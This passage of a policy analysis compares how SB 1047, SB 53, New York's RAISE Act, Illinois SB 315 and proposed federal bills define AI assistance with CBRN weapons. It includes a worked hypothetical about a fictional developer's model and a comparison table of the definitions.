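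The bill called the danger "critical harm", which for weapons meant the creation or use of a CBRN weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties". It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or "materially enabling" such harm. A ban on release needs a clearer boundary than a reporting duty, and casualties are easier to count than lowered barriers, but the bill did not define "mass casualties". Damage of $500 million was an alternative threshold for cyberattacks and for crimes by poorly supervised AI, but not for weapons. A radiological device that closed a port without hurting anyone could therefore have counted only under a catch-all category for other harms of comparable severity.

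The closest phrase to "non-experts" in SB 1047 is "ordinary person", which the bill used to exclude some harms. A harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from a source other than a covered model. This gave the bill a baseline, which the order's weapons clause lacks, but the baseline included information from smaller AI models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, was trained with far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it would not have been a covered model. If it already gave the public certain instructions, the developer of a larger model that repeated them could have used the exclusion.

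### SB 53 separates the model from the danger

California's second attempt, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The definition has no minimum number of parameters, cost condition or test of dangerous capabilities, so a developer can tell before training whether the law will cover its model.

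SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its computing-power threshold, which only partly solves a problem with BIS's proposed reporting rule. If two companies each do part of the training and only their combined total crosses the threshold, the finished model is apparently a frontier model. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. Arguably neither company has, so California could have a frontier model for which nobody has any duties.

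The danger has its own term, "catastrophic risk". For weapons, it has six elements:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- It comes from the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
- The model will "materially contribute" to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
- All of that harm arises from a single incident.
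- The model provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.

The term mainly determines which risks a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, has to address in its published safety framework. It does not affect which models the law covers. Vague wording matters less in a safety framework than in deciding which models are covered, because a company unsure whether a risk qualifies can include it.

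A company can also comply with SB 53 by writing very little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the example of xAI, which published a "barebones" framework that covers its practices in general terms. He thinks California was right to impose few obligations, but sees no realistic way under the law to make xAI match its competitors' level of detail.

### "Expert-level assistance" and the lowered barrier

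The order's weapons clause concerns whether a non-expert can now do something that used to be too hard. SB 53's phrase "expert-level assistance" instead describes the quality of the help. The law does not define the phrase, but the most natural meaning is help as good as a human expert would give.

Under that meaning, testers don't need novices. They can compare a model's answers with those of experts, which costs much less than eight weeks in a laboratory. The leading models of 2025 had arguably reached expert level in virology, yet they did not increase the number of novices who finished the core tasks in Active Site's laboratory trial. A model can therefore give expert-level help without clearly lowering the barrier for beginners. A model below expert level could also lower that barrier, just as a patient but mediocre tutor may help beginners more than a brilliant one.

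The phrase could also mean help advanced enough to be useful to an expert. This meaning would exclude basic tutoring, however many people it reached. The first meaning seems better because people normally call a chess program "expert-level" if it plays like an expert, whether or not experts learn from it.

Under either meaning, the phrase covers help to anyone, including trained chemists in a terrorist group, whom the weapons clause leaves out, and scientists working for a foreign government. Anthropic's warning about what well-resourced groups could do with Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards fits California's wording much better than the wording in Biden's order.

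Unlike the weapons clause, the threshold of 50 people excludes a crude device that would injure only a few. It also makes the developer consider all the steps needed for an attack, whereas section 3(k) left it unclear whether help with a single step was enough to meet the definition.

This wording requires a harder prediction, because testers can measure how many novices finish a task but not how many people a future attack will kill. The phrase "foreseeable and material" also sets no minimum probability. If a model created a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak that would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, but a developer could still argue that a 0.1% chance is not material.

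SB 53 covers fewer activities than the order's weapons clause. Its phrase "creation or release" leaves out "acquire", so advice on stealing a finished weapon might not count. "Release", like "synthesize" in the order, suits a gas or a pathogen better than a nuclear bomb.

SB 53 sets a better baseline than SB 1047 because it excludes only information that people could already find "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model. Help from a new chatbot is therefore not excluded just because an older one gave the same help, and a series of small improvements cannot keep raising the baseline. A model that combines scattered facts from 200 papers into one workable plan has also arguably produced something that was not available in a similar form, even if every fact was public.

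Unlike section 3(k), SB 53 allows safeguards to affect whether a model poses a risk under its definition. California's definition concerns the risk from what a developer does with a model, and releasing a model with effective filters creates less risk than publishing its weights. Anthropic could therefore reasonably assess the risk of deploying Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 differently, although they are the same underlying model. The definition also covers "storage" of a model, which includes the risk that someone steals the weights, and filters cannot prevent that.

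### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), she signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the 2025 version and copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Enforcement starts on 1 January 2027.

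Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three statutes as a common state model.

The laws differ mainly in what developers have to do. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep a statement of their business and ownership details on file with the state and to pay a charge. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

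Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, starting in 2028. An auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the law's transparency requirements, which include following the developer's own safety framework. The developer will still choose the thresholds in that framework, so an auditor could approve its compliance without deciding whether its model gives "expert-level assistance". Bullock also warns that auditors may compete to be the least demanding, because developers will choose and pay them and the law gives the state no explicit power to write detailed standards.

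All three laws also share a weakness in their definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If the model could help someone make a weapon, a warning is most useful soon after the theft, before anyone has been hurt.

### The federal draft

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) was a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Members of Congress circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The text is dated 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his order on frontier models.

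Bullock found that the drafters copied some of the federal draft's transparency provisions "almost verbatim" from California's SB 53. But on weapons, SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance", while the draft refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a CBRN weapon. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the draft's definitions with those in the state laws and notes several differences, but not this one.

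The change removes any standard for the quality of the help. Mediocre help would count if the public could not get it elsewhere, and advice about one person's particular mistakes is rarely available elsewhere. Almost any capable chatbot can give some such advice, so the harm threshold would have to separate the dangerous models from the rest.

The new phrase is also ambiguous. The developer of a chatbot that anyone can use could argue, though weakly, that the chatbot's advice is itself publicly available. Another developer could argue more plausibly that a rival's public model already gives the same help. The state laws rule out both arguments by excluding only information from a source "other than a foundation model", a phrase the draft lacks.

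Obernolte and Trahan also dropped the state definition's requirements that the harm arise from a "single incident" and that the model "materially contribute" to it, although the harm still had to be a "result" of what the model did. Their list of reportable incidents included any unauthorised access to model weights, even if no one was hurt. But they excluded developers with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws place some duties on frontier developers of any size.

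The federal draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass even if it was more dangerous than a less useful model that failed. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists "CBRN uplift" among the risks that auditors would assess. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk does not use the word "uplift" or require a comparison of people with and without the model.

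### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The House sent the bill to two committees, and neither had acted on it by early September. The sponsors do not seem to have introduced the rest of the draft.

The bill keeps "assistance that is not publicly available" and extends it to cyber weapons. It restores "materially contribute", "single incident" and the exclusion for information from sources other than foundation models. That exclusion weakens the argument about rival chatbots, but the ambiguous phrase remains. The sponsors evidently meant help that people could not get in any other way, because the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes it as "assistance not otherwise publicly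 available". Adding "otherwise" to the bill would make this clearer.

The definition would have greater consequences in the federal draft than in the state laws, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that is present or impending. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Lawyers might therefore have to argue about whether certain advice was publicly available while a company's main product was offline. Under the 2023 order, a similar dispute would have concerned reporting requirements.

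The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the computing threshold, but not lower it. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, even though these are the main reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computing. If 10<sup>25</sup> operations became enough to produce a model with a dangerous ability, only Congress could extend the law to cover such models.

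The sponsors aimed the bill's limits on state regulation at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If Congress passed the bill, "not publicly available" could replace "expert-level" as the main American test for AI help with weapons. The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development more broadly, but only for three years. Bullock called that draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state law.

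### One model under each wording

Larkfield, the invented company from the reporting example, trained a general language model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose it has annual revenue of $600 million, and its testers find that the model gives many novices a little help with a crude chemical weapon but gives experts none. On a harmless stand-in task, 1% of novices succeed with a search engine alone and 2% succeed when they also have the model. Experts succeed 30% of the time with or without the model.

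If 1,000 novices with violent aims tried to make the weapon, and the test results carried over, the model would lead to about ten extra attacks. If each attack seriously injured 12 people, the total would be 120, but no single attack would exceed 12.

The weapons clause covers help given to the novices and sets no minimum number of casualties. The dispute would be over whether a rise from 1% to 2% is "substantial" and whether the risk is serious enough.

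SB 1047 would not have covered the model. At Heim and Koessler's price, the training run cost about $84 million, less than the required $100 million. Even if the run had cost more, 12 injuries would probably not have counted as "mass casualties".

The three state laws cover the model because of its computing total, and Larkfield is large enough that it must have a safety framework. But the danger the testers found does not count as a catastrophic risk under these laws, because no single incident would seriously injure more than 50 people. Larkfield could leave the ten extra attacks out of its risk assessments and still comply.

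The result is different under the June draft. It omits the words "single incident", so a lawyer could add the attacks together and reach 120 injuries. The model's advice about each novice's mistakes was probably not publicly available, so this could qualify as a catastrophic risk. It would not qualify under the FRONTIER Act, because the sponsors put "single incident" back.

Now suppose the success rates are the same, but the weapon is a pathogen that could kill thousands of people in one outbreak. Such an outbreak could meet every harm threshold, so the result under the state laws depends on whether the model's help is "expert-level". Experts gain nothing from the model, but this may be because they already know what it tells novices. If so, its help is expert-level in the natural sense of the phrase, even though few novices can use it. If the advice is only as good as a keen student's, the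 risk falls outside the state definition, although the model would still lead to about ten extra successes for every 1,000 attempts.

Under the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would have a catastrophic risk to manage if the advice was not publicly available and the danger was foreseeable and material, regardless of how good the advice was.

### The wordings side by side

The table covers only the parts of each text that concern CBRN weapons.

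| Text | Trigger for coverage | Who receives the help | Degree of help | Harm threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 order, section 3(k) | Description of the model plus a capability test; for reporting, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (10<sup>23</sup> for biological models) | Non-experts | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | "Serious risk", with no number |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million in computing | Anyone | "Materially enabled", beyond what an ordinary person could reasonably find without a covered model | "Mass casualties", undefined |
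| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | Foundation model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Anyone | "Expert-level assistance", beyond information available without a foundation model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Foundation model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; developer's revenue above $50 million | Anyone | "Assistance that is not publicly available" | The same numbers, but not limited to a single incident |
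| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Foundation model, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Anyone | "Assistance that is not publicly available", beyond information available without a foundation model | The same numbers, in a single incident |
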